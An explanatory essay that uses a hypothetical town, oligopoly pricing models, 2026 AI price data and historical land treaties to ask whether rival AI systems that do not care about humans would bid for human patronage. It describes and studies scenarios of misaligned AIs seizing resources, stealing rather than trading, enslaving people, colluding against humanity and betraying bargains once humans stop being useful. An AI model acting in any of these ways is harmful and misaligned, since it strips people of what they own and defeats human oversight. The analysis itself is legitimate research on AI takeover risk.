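# Would rival AI systems compete for humans as customers?

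## The question and the ideas it rests on

Much writing on the risks of advanced AI assumes that one system will end up in control of everything. In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several AI systems of similar strength exist side by side for a long time, and none can overpower the rest. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) calls a multipolar outcome with only a few systems an "AI-oligopoly", after the economists' word for a market with a handful of sellers. Buyers usually do better with several sellers than with one, and this doesn't depend on the sellers caring about them. Some people hope that humans could benefit from rival AI systems in the same way, even if none of the systems cares about humans at all.

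A hypothetical town of 40,000 people has a reservoir, some savings, and a council that issues water permits. Two AI systems operate nearby. The factoring system exists to factor ever larger numbers and needs water to cool its computers. The coral system exists to cover the seabed with coral and needs water to mix concrete for its reefs. Neither places any value on the townspeople's welfare, and neither can destroy the other. Each would gain from getting the permit, so the factoring system offers the town cheap electricity in return for the water. The coral system then offers electricity and a hospital, and the factoring system has to improve its offer or go without. The town gets a hospital because it can choose between the two systems.

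### Where the hope comes from

Several writers have come close to this idea, though most of them did not use the example of a shop. In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether humans would be safer with one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) or with many. They imagine that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler, but if a large population of AIs survives, roughly a tenth of them will be advocates for humans. That argument doesn't apply to the town, which has no such advocates. Their other argument, which is closer to the idea here, is that humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do among large ones, even where most of the AIs do not share human values. They also concede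 that long wars between AIs could make humanity a "civilian casualty".

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, considers a harsher case in which the AIs have no reason to obey human law. Wu expects such systems to enslave people while people are useful and ignore them later, but still thinks people would be more likely to survive with several AIs than with one. An AI might block a rival's attempt to exterminate humans if it thought the extermination would help the rival more than itself, and it might deal with its rivals before turning to humans. Wu cites a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam. The fisherman sells nothing to either animal, though, and gains only while they are busy fighting.

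The earliest and closest precedent for treating humans as customers is the economist Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). Hanson asks the reader to imagine choosing another country to live in. A sensible emigrant would look for low prices, secure property and little predation, and would not care much about the locals' values. Hanson argues that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans would be like retirees choosing where to live, with few skills to offer but an income from what they own. Such retirees are customers, but Hanson relies on law to protect them. The robots must keep the peace with humans by the same rules they use among themselves.

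The novelist David Brin proposes using rivalry between AIs to protect humans. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) wants to reward AIs for exposing one another's faults, and suggests computer memory, processor space or access to real-world resources as rewards. He adds that the AIs must be separate individuals, since systems controlled by one corporation would not be rivals. In a later short essay, Brin (2026) still held that this sort of competition is the only method that has ever tamed human predators.

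In a forum discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a post about an AI takeover scenario, a commenter called GideonF suggested that one misaligned AI might find it easier to make a deal with humanity than with its two rivals. It would use human resources to defeat them and keep, say, 80 percent of everything within reach, whereas an even split among the three AIs would leave it a third. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden thought it more likely that the AIs would coordinate against humanity and divide the spoils. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* likewise describes the plan to "play them off against each other" and rejects it.

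Economic models do not settle the question either. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) finds that competition limits how much an AI ruler takes from its subjects when they can flee to a rival. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models a network of AI providers and their users and finds an equilibrium in which the most powerful AI agents bring no economic benefit to humans or weaker AIs.

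### Misalignment, patronage and the gains from a deal

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals give no weight, or the wrong weight, to human welfare. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) uses the word for systems that pursue goals humans do not desire, while Thompson takes the stricter case of zero weight. The factoring system is misaligned in the strict sense. It is not hostile to the town, and it would pay for the town's water just as it would pay for a pump.

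It matters whether the weight is wrong or zero. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that several differently misaligned AIs, competing to serve one user, can leave that user about as well off as a perfectly aligned AI would. The proof assumes that the user's utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is for the user, lies close to some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions. For example, an adviser that is too cautious and one that is too bold can average out to roughly what the user wants. But no average of the goals of factoring numbers and growing coral comes close to what the town wants. The theorem applies to AIs whose errors offset one another, so the hope about the town needs some other support.

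That support would have to come from patronage, which is anything a human gives one AI system and can withhold from its rivals. Patronage may be money, legitimacy or access rights. Legitimacy is recognition by people and institutions that an AI system may rightfully hold a power or a position. Access rights are permissions that humans can grant or refuse, such as permits, accounts, credentials, land use and legal standing. Because patronage depends on the power to withhold, the council's signature on a permit is not patronage if the coral system can pump the reservoir dry without one, even if the council believes it is.

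Some invented figures show what each side could gain. Before the AI systems arrived, the townspeople lived on goods worth $100 million a year. The systems have since bid up the price of land and power, and without a deal the town now lives on $70 million. The factoring system offers medical care that the town values at $8 million a year, in return for water that the town values at $3 million. The system values the water at $10 million and would spend $2 million to supply the care.

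Surplus is what a party gains from a deal beyond what it gives up. The town's surplus, which economists call consumer surplus because the town is the buyer, is $5 million, and the factoring system's is $8 million. Competition matters to the town because a second bidder could force the system to give up part of its $8 million by providing better care.

Marginal cost is the cost to a seller of supplying one more unit, here treating one more patient. If software does most of the work, this may be a few cents of electricity. The factoring system doesn't value money for its own sake, but treating the patient uses electricity it could have used for factoring. Even a very cheap service is therefore a small loss to it unless the town gives something in return.

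The outside option is what a party gets if it makes no deal. For the town that is $70 million, down from the $100 million it had before the AI systems came. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds an argument on this difference. Bargaining guarantees each side only its outside option, and the arrival of a stronger party can lower that option without violence, by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. Buying the medical care brings the town to $75 million. The town gets real consumer surplus from the deal, but it is still $25 million a year worse off than if the AI systems had never come. A hope that rivalry will "serve humans" could mean that people do better than they would with no deal, or better than they would if the AI systems had never come. The second is much harder to satisfy.

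The last term is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain one period from now is worth today. At a discount factor of 0.9, the factoring system's $8 million a year, counted from this year and continuing forever, is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = $80 million now. At 0.5, it is worth 8/(1 − 0.5) = $16 million. Suppose the system could seize the reservoir for a single gain of $50 million, after which it would get nothing more from the town. Even if it didn't care about the town, it would keep trading if it were patient (0.9), but it would seize the reservoir if it were impatient (0.5).

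### Customers and four other roles

Humans could matter to AI systems in several ways, and rivalry does not help people equally in all of them.

| Role | Test | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Does the person give something voluntarily, and could the person give it to someone else? | The council weighs two offers for the water permit. |
| Worker | Does the AI pay for the person's labour? | Engineers mend the cooling pumps for a wage. |
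| Prize | Does the winner of a fight between AIs get what the person has, whatever the person wants? | The stronger system takes the reservoir. |
| Captive | Does the AI take part of what the person produces, while the person can neither refuse nor leave? | The factoring system fences the town in and takes a third of its harvest. |
| Bystander | Would the AI's plans stay the same if the person vanished? | Both systems find water elsewhere and forget the town. |

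Workers and customers are the hardest to tell apart because, like a customer, an engineer who can quit and join the coral system gives something voluntarily and could give it to someone else. They differ in whether a machine can replace what they give. A machine that mends pumps can replace the engineer, but it cannot replace the council's signature as long as the valve opens only with that signature. In practice the two roles depend on each other, since most households earn the money they spend by working.

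Some cases do not fit neatly into any one row. People who flee from one AI ruler to another, as in Thompson's model, can take their output elsewhere but cannot refuse to hand over a share of it, so they meet only one of the two conditions for being a customer. Wu's fisherman is a bystander who benefits by luck. And when one AI protects humans only to keep a rival from gaining by their extinction, it treats them much as it would treat a bridge that the rival wants destroyed. Those people may well survive, but they have no offers to choose between.

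### AI companies and AI systems as bidders

AI companies already compete for users with lower prices, free tiers and better products. People own and manage these companies, and the owners want money to spend on things that people enjoy. The bidders in the town are instead AI systems that hold resources and use them for their own goals, with no human shareholder collecting the profit.

Part of the reasoning about competition between companies also applies to rival AI systems. If two bidders each gain from a customer's choice, and they have not agreed to hold back, each has a reason to offer a little more than the other, whether or not it is kind. Applying the other things that make competition between companies work for their customers to AI systems requires separate arguments.

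Companies want people's money, but an AI system has a use for that money only if someone who owns what the system needs will accept it as payment. If machines supply everything the system uses, households may be unable to buy anything from it with their savings.

A company also has to buy goods it might otherwise steal, because courts and police enforce the owner's rights. Anyone who argues that AI systems would trade with humans has to show that the systems would face a comparable penalty and that stealing would leave them worse off than trading.

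Promises raise a similar difficulty. If a company breaks a contract, a court can seize its assets. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the same legal rights that corporations have to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them, partly so that humans and AIs can trade over long periods. Legal rights alone would not be enough. Thane Ruthenis, replying to GideonF in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, objected that humans could neither verify nor enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they stopped being useful.

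Two AI systems also may not be two separate bidders. Rival companies have different owners, and one owner's loss is often another's gain. But Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or systems under one developer, may bargain as a single party. Brin demands separate individuals in response to the same problem. The factoring system and the coral system compete for the water because their goals differ, but two copies of the factoring system might have no reason to bid against each other.

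Even if all these arguments succeed, there is a limit to what humans can gain from rivalry between AIs. Mohseni considers two or more AIs that don't care about humans and bid for the human population as a partner, which only one of them can have. They raise their offers until the winner does no better than the losers. Humans then receive the full value of what they add to the AI's output, provided this is enough to sustain the labour and institutions the AI depends on. If an AI could achieve 80 percent as much without humans, the bids can rise to 20 percent of all resources. If it could achieve 99 percent as much, they can rise to only 1 percent, and if it could achieve just as much, they stay at zero, however many bidders there are.

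The question therefore has two parts. The first is what humans would have to supply that AI systems indifferent to them would bid for. The second is what happens to those humans when the systems stop bidding.

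## What price and quantity competition give a buyer

Economists have two standard models of a market with only a few sellers. In Cournot competition, sellers choose quantities and the market sets the price. In Bertrand competition, sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Antoine Augustin Cournot published his model in 1838, after looking at two sellers of spring water. Joseph Bertrand attacked it in an 1883 review, arguing that the rivals would undercut each other's prices. With the same buyers and costs, the two models give very different predictions of how much a second seller helps buyers.

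Suppose the buyers are the townspeople, who want medical consultations that the AI systems can supply. If P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of consultations sold in a day, demand is P = 100 − Q. Nobody buys at $100, and each dollar off the price sells one more consultation a day. Each consultation uses $20 of computing power, so marginal cost is $20. For now, the example assumes that the AI systems want dollars as much as any company does.

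Someone who would have paid $90 and pays $60 gains $30. The sum of these gains over all buyers, called consumer surplus, is the area of a triangle with base Q and height 100 − P. Since 100 − P equals Q, consumer surplus is Q²/2.

### From one seller to many

If the factoring system is the only seller, its profit is (100 − Q − 20) × Q, or 80Q − Q². One more sale adds 80 − 2Q to profit, which falls to zero at Q = 40. The system therefore sells 40 consultations at $60 each and makes $1,600 in profit, while consumer surplus is 40²/2 = $800. Another 40 people would pay more than the $20 their consultation costs, but they go without because the system could sell to them only by cutting the price for everyone else.

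Now the coral system starts selling as well, and each system decides how many consultations to supply, q₁ for the factoring system and q₂ for the coral system. The factoring system's profit is (80 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, and its best choice is q₁ = (80 − q₂)/2. If the coral system supplies 40, the factoring system's best reply is 20. The coral system's best reply to 20 is 30, the best reply to 30 is 25, and the replies converge to 80/3, or about 26.67. At that point neither system gains by changing its quantity. Together they sell 53.33 consultations at $46.67 each. Consumer surplus rises to about $1,422, and each seller makes $711.

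The price stays well above cost because each extra sale lowers the price a system gets for its other sales. One more consultation at $46.67 would bring in $26.67 above its cost, but it would also lower the price by a dollar on the 26.67 consultations the system already sells, so the system would gain nothing by selling it.

The same reasoning works for any number n of identical sellers. Each supplies 80/(n + 1), so the total is Q = 80n/(n + 1). The price is 20 + 80/(n + 1), and consumer surplus is 3,200 × (n/(n + 1))².

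| Sellers | Quantity | Price | Consumer surplus | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $60 | $800 | $1,600 |
| 2 | 53.33 | $46.67 | $1,422 | $1,422 |
| 3 | 60 | $40 | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| 5 | 66.67 | $33.33 | $2,222 | $889 |
| 10 | 72.73 | $27.27 | $2,645 | $529 |
| 19 | 76 | $24 | $2,888 | $304 |

The second seller adds $622 to consumer surplus and the third adds $378, but the eleventh adds only about $44. Buyers need 19 sellers to get 90 percent of the $3,200 they would get if price equaled cost. An oligopoly of three or four AI systems would leave them far below that level.

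### Why two price-setters can be enough

In Bertrand's model, sellers compete on price. If both systems charge $46.67, each makes $711. If the factoring system then cuts its price by a cent, every buyer comes to it and its profit nearly doubles. The coral system has the same reason to go a cent lower. The undercutting stops at $20, because a seller charging less would lose money on every sale and one charging more would sell nothing. At that price the town buys 80 consultations and consumer surplus is 80²/2 = $3,200. The sellers make no profit, and adding a third seller would not change any of these results.

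Quantity and price competition differ in what each seller expects its rival to do. In quantity competition, a Cournot seller takes the rival's quantity as fixed, so it can sell more only by pushing down the price for everyone. A Bertrand seller, which competes on price, expects the rival's price to stay fixed and can therefore win the whole market by undercutting that price by one cent.

Simple computer programs often reach Bertrand's result without being programmed with any economics. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, matched seven standard learning programs in pairs for ten million rounds of selling identical goods. One, called UCB, favours prices it has little data on. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended with prices near marginal cost, as did 5 of the 7 pairings with it. Programs that learned only from their own profits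 needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to get there. Language models kept prices above cost in some set-ups.

### What keeps the price above cost

The undercutting argument assumes that one seller can serve the entire town. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, an Irish economist, showed in 1897 that when neither seller can, prices can cycle without ever settling. Suppose each system can supply at most 30 consultations a day, and the town wants 80 at $20. If the coral system charges $20 and sells all 30 of its consultations to the buyers willing to pay the most, the factoring system can charge the remaining buyers $45, sell 25 consultations and make a profit of $625. So $20 is no longer a stable price. The coral system then does better by charging just under $45, the factoring system undercuts it, and the price falls in this way to about $41. Below that, a system earns more by going back to $45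 and serving the buyers its rival cannot, which starts the cycle again.

Tighter limits are worse for the town. If each system can supply only 20 consultations, both sell out at $60, the monopoly price, without having made any agreement. Neither has a reason to cut its price because it has nothing more to sell.

Sellers usually choose how much capacity to build. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, study a market where two sellers build capacity, see what the other has built, and then set prices. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium is Cournot's. In the town, if the $20 covers building capacity as well as running it, each system would build enough for 26.67 consultations and the price would be $46.67. Price competition therefore gives buyers the full $3,200 only if the sellers can also expand after they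 see how many people want to buy.

Competition also lowers prices less when the products differ, because a buyer gains from a second seller only to the extent that it can replace the first. The factoring system's consultations might be better for heart trouble and the coral system's for children. Suppose that when one system raises its price by a dollar, d customers move to the rival and another half a customer stops buying consultations altogether. The factoring system then sells 50 − (d + ½)p₁ + d × p₂, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is the coral system's. When the prices are equal, total demand is the same as before. If each system picks its best price given the other's, both charge 20 + 40/(1 + d). If no customer would switch, d is 0 and the price is $60, as under monopoly. The price is $40 when d is 1 and $24 when d is 9.

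Unequal costs also leave the buyer with less. If a consultation costs the factoring system $20 to supply and the coral system $30, the factoring system takes all the customers by charging just under $30, which the coral system can't match without losing money. The factoring system makes about $700, and consumer surplus is about $2,450.

Auctions work similarly. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform that sends a user's questions to the cheapest AI provider whose answers are good enough and pays that provider according to the second-lowest bid. A provider's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives, so it has no reason to overstate its costs. Over time, the winner's margin approaches the gap between the second-lowest cost and its own.

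The same rule applies to the water permit, with the AI systems paying. Suppose the coral system values the water at $6 million a year, the factoring system values it at $10 million, and both can provide power and hospitals at the same cost. The factoring system then has to spend about $6 million on the town to win, and it keeps the other $4 million. The town's gain depends on how much the losing system values the water.

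Price competition can also keep sellers out of the market when they must pay some costs before the first sale. Suppose that developing the medical software costs $1,000 for each day of use, on top of the $20 per consultation. Two Bertrand sellers would each lose that $1,000 a day, because a price of $20 covers only the consultations. A second system that foresees this loss may never enter, leaving buyers with a monopolist that charges $60.

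### Computing power and software that is cheap to copy

Some of the goods an AI system could offer people are finished pieces of information, such as a vaccine design, a program or a course of lessons. Once one exists, another copy costs almost nothing, and making a copy doesn't limit how many more can be made. Bertrand's model fits such goods well. Two systems with equally good vaccine designs could bid the price down to nearly zero.

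Cournot's model fits services that use computing power each time they are provided. A diagnosis or a day spent running a power station occupies chips that could be used for something else, and new chips and data centres take a long time to build. So sellers must choose their capacity well before they know what price they will get, as in Kreps and Scheinkman's two-stage market.

Many AI services mix price and quantity competition. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are in a file that anyone who has it can copy, but running the model for a million users takes many chips. When a company publishes its weights, any firm with chips can sell access. This adds sellers, but computing power is still limited.

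AI systems with goals of their own would have another reason to ration computing power. A company with idle chips wants to rent them out, but the factoring system never has idle chips because it can always factor another number. It would set aside only as much computing power for the town as the payment made up for in lost factoring. If a handful of AI systems compete in services like these, the town should expect something closer to the first rows of the table than to the full $3,200.

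### Bargains first, higher prices later

In both models, customers choose again every day and have no switching costs. A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by moving to a rival, whether money, time or equipment that no longer works. Customers with high switching costs are locked in.

A household might buy medical care one year at a time from either of two AI systems. Care costs either system $20 a year to supply, and changing supplier after the first year costs the household $30 in lost records and repeated tests. In the second year, switching to the rival at a price of $20 would cost the household $50 in total, so the current supplier can charge just under $50 and make about $30. Both systems anticipate this profit, so they compete for the household at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's $30 is worth $27 now, and they bid the first year's price down to $20 − $27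 = −$7, which means the winner pays the household $7 to join.

With the same discount factor, the household pays −7 + 0.9 × 50 = $38 over the two years, the same as if it bought at cost each year (20 + 0.9 × 20 = $38). So lock-in need not harm people who choose between competing sellers before it begins, because the sellers compensate them in advance for their later losses.

This depends on several conditions. If the sellers are impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, they value next year's $30 at $15, and the opening price is $5. The household then pays 5 + 0.9 × 50 = $50. It also loses if the supplier unexpectedly raises the switching cost to $70 after the household has joined, because the second-year price can then go up to $90 and no earlier discount makes up for the increase. People born into a household that is already locked in had no part in the original bargain.

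The town could easily end up in this position. After ten years of cheap electricity and a free hospital, its wiring and medical records might work only with the factoring system's machines, and its own doctors might have retired. A rival would then have to offer better terms and pay to replace everything. The factoring system could worsen its terms by almost the cost of that replacement without losing the town. The council would have more bargaining power if it bought electricity from one system and medical care from the other, and kept its records in a form that both could read.

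AI may also make switching easier. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that AI agents shopping for people could increase competition among sellers by having lower search costs or knowing more about the products. An agent that can compare every offer each morning and move the records itself would considerably reduce the household's $30. They also warn that such agents might favour particular marketplaces or fall under a third party's influence, in which case the lower search costs would not help the buyer much.

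### The market for AI services in 2026

Developers who buy AI services pay by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word, and pay more per token for text the model writes than for text they send in. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the two companies' prices from June to October and describes the cuts as tit-for-tat. The table adds a planned rise that Anthropic cancelled, taken from the price log *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (oaoage), and a rise by Google reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026).

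| Date in 2026 | Model | Earlier or planned price per million tokens (input / output) | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 10 August | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 (planned for September) | stays at $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
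| 1 December | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 |

Price cuts like these could come from competition, lower costs or both. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency, citing a 20 percent fall in the cost of serving the model and a gain of more than 15 percent in the efficiency of producing tokens. Those two gains are much too small to explain an 80 percent cut on their own, though the company also credits other improvements without giving figures. Woolf thinks rivals' prices played a part, since developers can change models with a single setting and many companies sell adequate substitutes. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models with published weights.

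Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models and so exaggerate the trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast. To estimate how much of this comes from better algorithms, it takes the price trend for models with published weights and removes the part due to cheaper hardware.

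Even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall. If the cost of a consultation drops from $20 to $10, the price falls from $60 to $55 under monopoly, from $46.67 to $40 with two Cournot sellers, and from $20 to $10 under Bertrand competition. In this example, more of the saving reaches the buyer when competition is stronger. With the town's demand, a monopolist with no costs would still charge $50, so no fall in costs could produce an 80 percent price cut. But under some other demand curves, a monopolist charges a fixed multiple of its cost, so an 80 percent fall in cost would cut its price by 80 percent. OpenAI's price cut is therefore consistent with strong competition but doesn't prove it.

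In November 2026, the average price of large AI models, weighted by use, was 39 percent lower than in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Paid use rose 79 percent, but spending rose only 8 percent. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and found that 83 percent kept the same list price all month. Among the rest, there were 129 cuts and 123 rises. The two sources may cover different sales, but together they suggest that much of the fall in the average came from customers moving to cheaper models. Meanwhile, the cost of renting computing chips went up, according to EconoTimes.

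Google's doubled price looks like a mild case of the bargain-then-raise pattern. Google had labelled the lower rate as introductory and had published the date of the increase on its price page weeks earlier. Google Cloud has also announced that some Gemini Flash prices will double on 1 January 2027. Anthropic planned the same kind of increase for Sonnet 5 but dropped it. As long as developers can switch suppliers by changing one setting, a seller that raises its price risks losing them. Companies that build their whole business around one supplier's tools may find it harder to leave.

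Ordinary users pay little or nothing. *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Google cut its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that about three-quarters of the American users surveyed in March had no paid subscription.

Investors cover part of OpenAI's spending. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), based on audited accounts that Zitron obtained, reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in about $13 billion. This loss does not show that OpenAI sells its services below marginal cost. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) puts research and development at $19.2 billion and sales and marketing at $5.7 billion, which leaves about $9 billion in other costs, less than revenue. If OpenAI counts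 the cost of serving free users as marketing, the cost of serving all users could be as high as $14.8 billion, slightly more than revenue. Either way, most of the spending went on developing new models, and no company can keep spending like this without higher revenue or patient investors.

To find out what users gain, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked them whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each sum to draw a demand curve, then measured the area under it, as with the triangle in the town. In March 2026, the average user wanted $124.50 to give up the tools for a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year in the United States, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*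 has since put the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The increase since March came from growth in the number of users, as the value per user fell slightly.

The gains vary widely. Half of the users surveyed in March said they would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent said they would refuse even $500. People might act differently with real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with about $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue and conclude that users capture most of the benefit, but the revenue figure comes from a forecast made in 2025.

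The $183 billion also doesn't measure the benefit of competition, because the survey asked people to imagine losing every AI tool at once. Even the monopoly in the town produces $800 of consumer surplus, and only the surplus above that is due to competition. To measure competition's share of the $183 billion, we would need to know what a single seller would have charged. Users in the survey had 2.6 different tools on average, which suggests that many could lose one supplier without much trouble.

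The survey also doesn't show whether people are better off than they would be in a world without AI. An office worker might want $100 to give up AI for a month mainly because her colleagues would keep it and she would fall behind. She gets a large surplus from her subscription, but she might still prefer that nobody had AI. The town was in much the same position after its deal for medical care.

### Sellers that want money

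Today's sellers are companies, and they cut prices because they need the revenue. OpenAI must pay for staff and chips and is preparing to sell its shares to the public (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), so losing customers to Anthropic hurts it. Because companies answer to courts, customers comparing their prices can mostly assume that they will get what they pay for.

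An AI system acting for itself might have little use for dollars. Let v be the value to the system of one dollar, divided by the value to it of a dollar's worth of computing power. For a company that buys its computing power with money, v is 1. A consultation still uses $20 of computing power, so the lowest price the system will accept is $20/v. If v is 0.5, two Bertrand sellers stop undercutting each other at $40, and consumer surplus falls from $3,200 to $1,800. If v is 0.25, they stop at $80, and consumer surplus is $200. If v is 0.2, they need $100 per consultation, which nobody in the town would pay, so consumer surplus is zero however many AI systems there are.

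## What makes a human's patronage worth bidding for

An AI system that has little use for dollars may still want things that people hold, such as a water permit. People are then the sellers, and the AI systems offer electricity, hospitals or whatever else the town wants in exchange. In the earlier auction of the permit, the losing system went without water, but in practice it would look for another source. The resources it would need to get water there limit what it will offer the town.

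### The most a system will bid

Suppose the council auctions a ten-year permit to take the reservoir's winter overflow, which the town doesn't use. The water is worth $100 million to the factoring system and $80 million to the coral system, where dollars measure the resources a system would give up to get it. Either system could also desalinate seawater, which would cost the factoring system $30 million over the ten years and the coral system $50 million.

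A system won't pay the town more for water than the water is worth to it (V), or more than it would cost to get water without the town's consent (K). Its highest worthwhile bid is the smaller of V and K, which is $30 million for the factoring system and $50 million for the coral system.

In open bidding, the price rises until one bidder is left. The factoring system drops out at $30 million and builds a desalination plant, so the coral system gets the permit for about that much. Both systems value the water at far more than the town receives. If better filters cut the factoring system's K to $5 million, it drops out at that price, and the town gets only about $5 million. The water is still as useful, and the coral system needs it as much, but the cheapest alternative to the town's consent sets the price. Mohseni's limit on what AIs will bid for a human population likewise depends on how much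 they could achieve without humans.

The factoring system has its own reason to develop those filters. It ends up doing the desalination, so cutting the cost from $30 million to $5 million saves it $25 million. The town loses the same amount as a side effect, even if the system never considered the town.

A third bidder would partly protect the town. If another system values the water at $60 million and could produce the same amount by desalination for $45 million, the three limits are $30 million, $50 million and $45 million, and the town gets about $45 million. It still gets about $45 million after the factoring system's K falls to $5 million. This protection lasts only while one system alone has the cheap method. Once two systems can desalinate that much water for $5 million and sell it to others, nobody will pay the town much more than $5 million.

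### What the town needs for a lasting income

For the town to live on such payments, four things must be true:

- At least two rivals want what the town has.
- Neither can get it, or something equally good, much more cheaply by other means.
- The town can withhold it from one system and give it to another.
- The systems need it repeatedly.

The conditions about rivals and alternatives follow from the bidding rule, since the town receives the second-highest of the systems' maximum bids. The town has nothing to auction if it can't withhold its patronage. If the need for that patronage doesn't recur, the town makes one sale and then has to live on the proceeds.

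### When only one system wants it

If the coral system leaves, the factoring system has nobody to outbid. It would still pay up to $30 million to avoid desalinating, but the town has no use for the overflow and would be better off accepting almost any offer. If the two bargain equally well, they might settle on $15 million. If the factoring system can make a single final offer and stick to it, the town gets close to nothing.

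Something similar happened to Native nations selling land in North America. Chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations sold tracts to private companies in 1773 and 1775. In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court rejected titles bought this way. Chief Justice Marshall explained that the European powers had all wanted the continent and, to avoid war with one another, had settled on a rule that whichever nation discovered a territory got the "sole right of acquiring the soil from the natives". He held that the United States had inherited that right.

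Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that the rule kept prices low by stopping Europeans from bidding against each other. The Native nations still owned something valuable and could refuse to sell it, but they couldn't take a better offer from someone else.

### When a system has a cheaper way

K can also be the cost of taking something by force. Kades credits the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney with showing that the price of Native land depended on what each side expected to happen in a fight. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) studied the treaties and concluded that the US government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid. As in the town, the buyer's alternative, here taking the land by force, affected the price even when the buyer didn't use it.

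A fall in K can also lead people to take what they would otherwise have bought. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports Anderson and McChesney's finding that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The suggested cause is the standing army founded during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Once the army did the fighting, the settlers' own K was much lower. But Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the same research, says the peaceful period ended around 1830, before that army existed, so the army can't be the whole explanation.

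A buyer can also spend resources on lowering K before it makes an offer. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model this in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. In the model, settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and settlement that cuts off food supplies. The Native nation then chooses how much to resist, the settlers offer a payment for the land, and the nation accepts it or fights. The settlers use violence to reduce the payment, even when the nation accepts. Kades describes disease and the thinning of game having the same effect by weakening Native resistance, helped by laws that brought in the settlers who spread the disease and thinned the game.

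The effect also runs the other way. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, the settlers use less violence and pay more when outside activists make resistance easier. Anything that makes it harder to do without the town's consent, including help from outsiders, could likewise raise what the town receives.

A believable threat of punishment can also raise K. Thompson begins with an AI that wants zinc owned by humans and can buy or steal it. If it steals the zinc, the humans can take it back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power. They will do this only if it harms them less than losing the zinc would. The AI buys the zinc if it expects punishment, but steals it if it knows that punishing it would harm the humans more than the theft. A law against taking the town's water therefore protects the price only if the town would find it worthwhile to enforce.

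### When the town can't withhold it

If the council can't shut the valve, the town gets nothing. If it can shut the valve but can send the water only to the factoring system's site, the coral system's bid is useless and the town is back to bargaining with one buyer. The town also has to be able to withstand the effects of a refusal. If the townspeople depend on the coral system's hospital, withholding the permit could hurt them more than it hurts the coral system, which may wait for them to give in.

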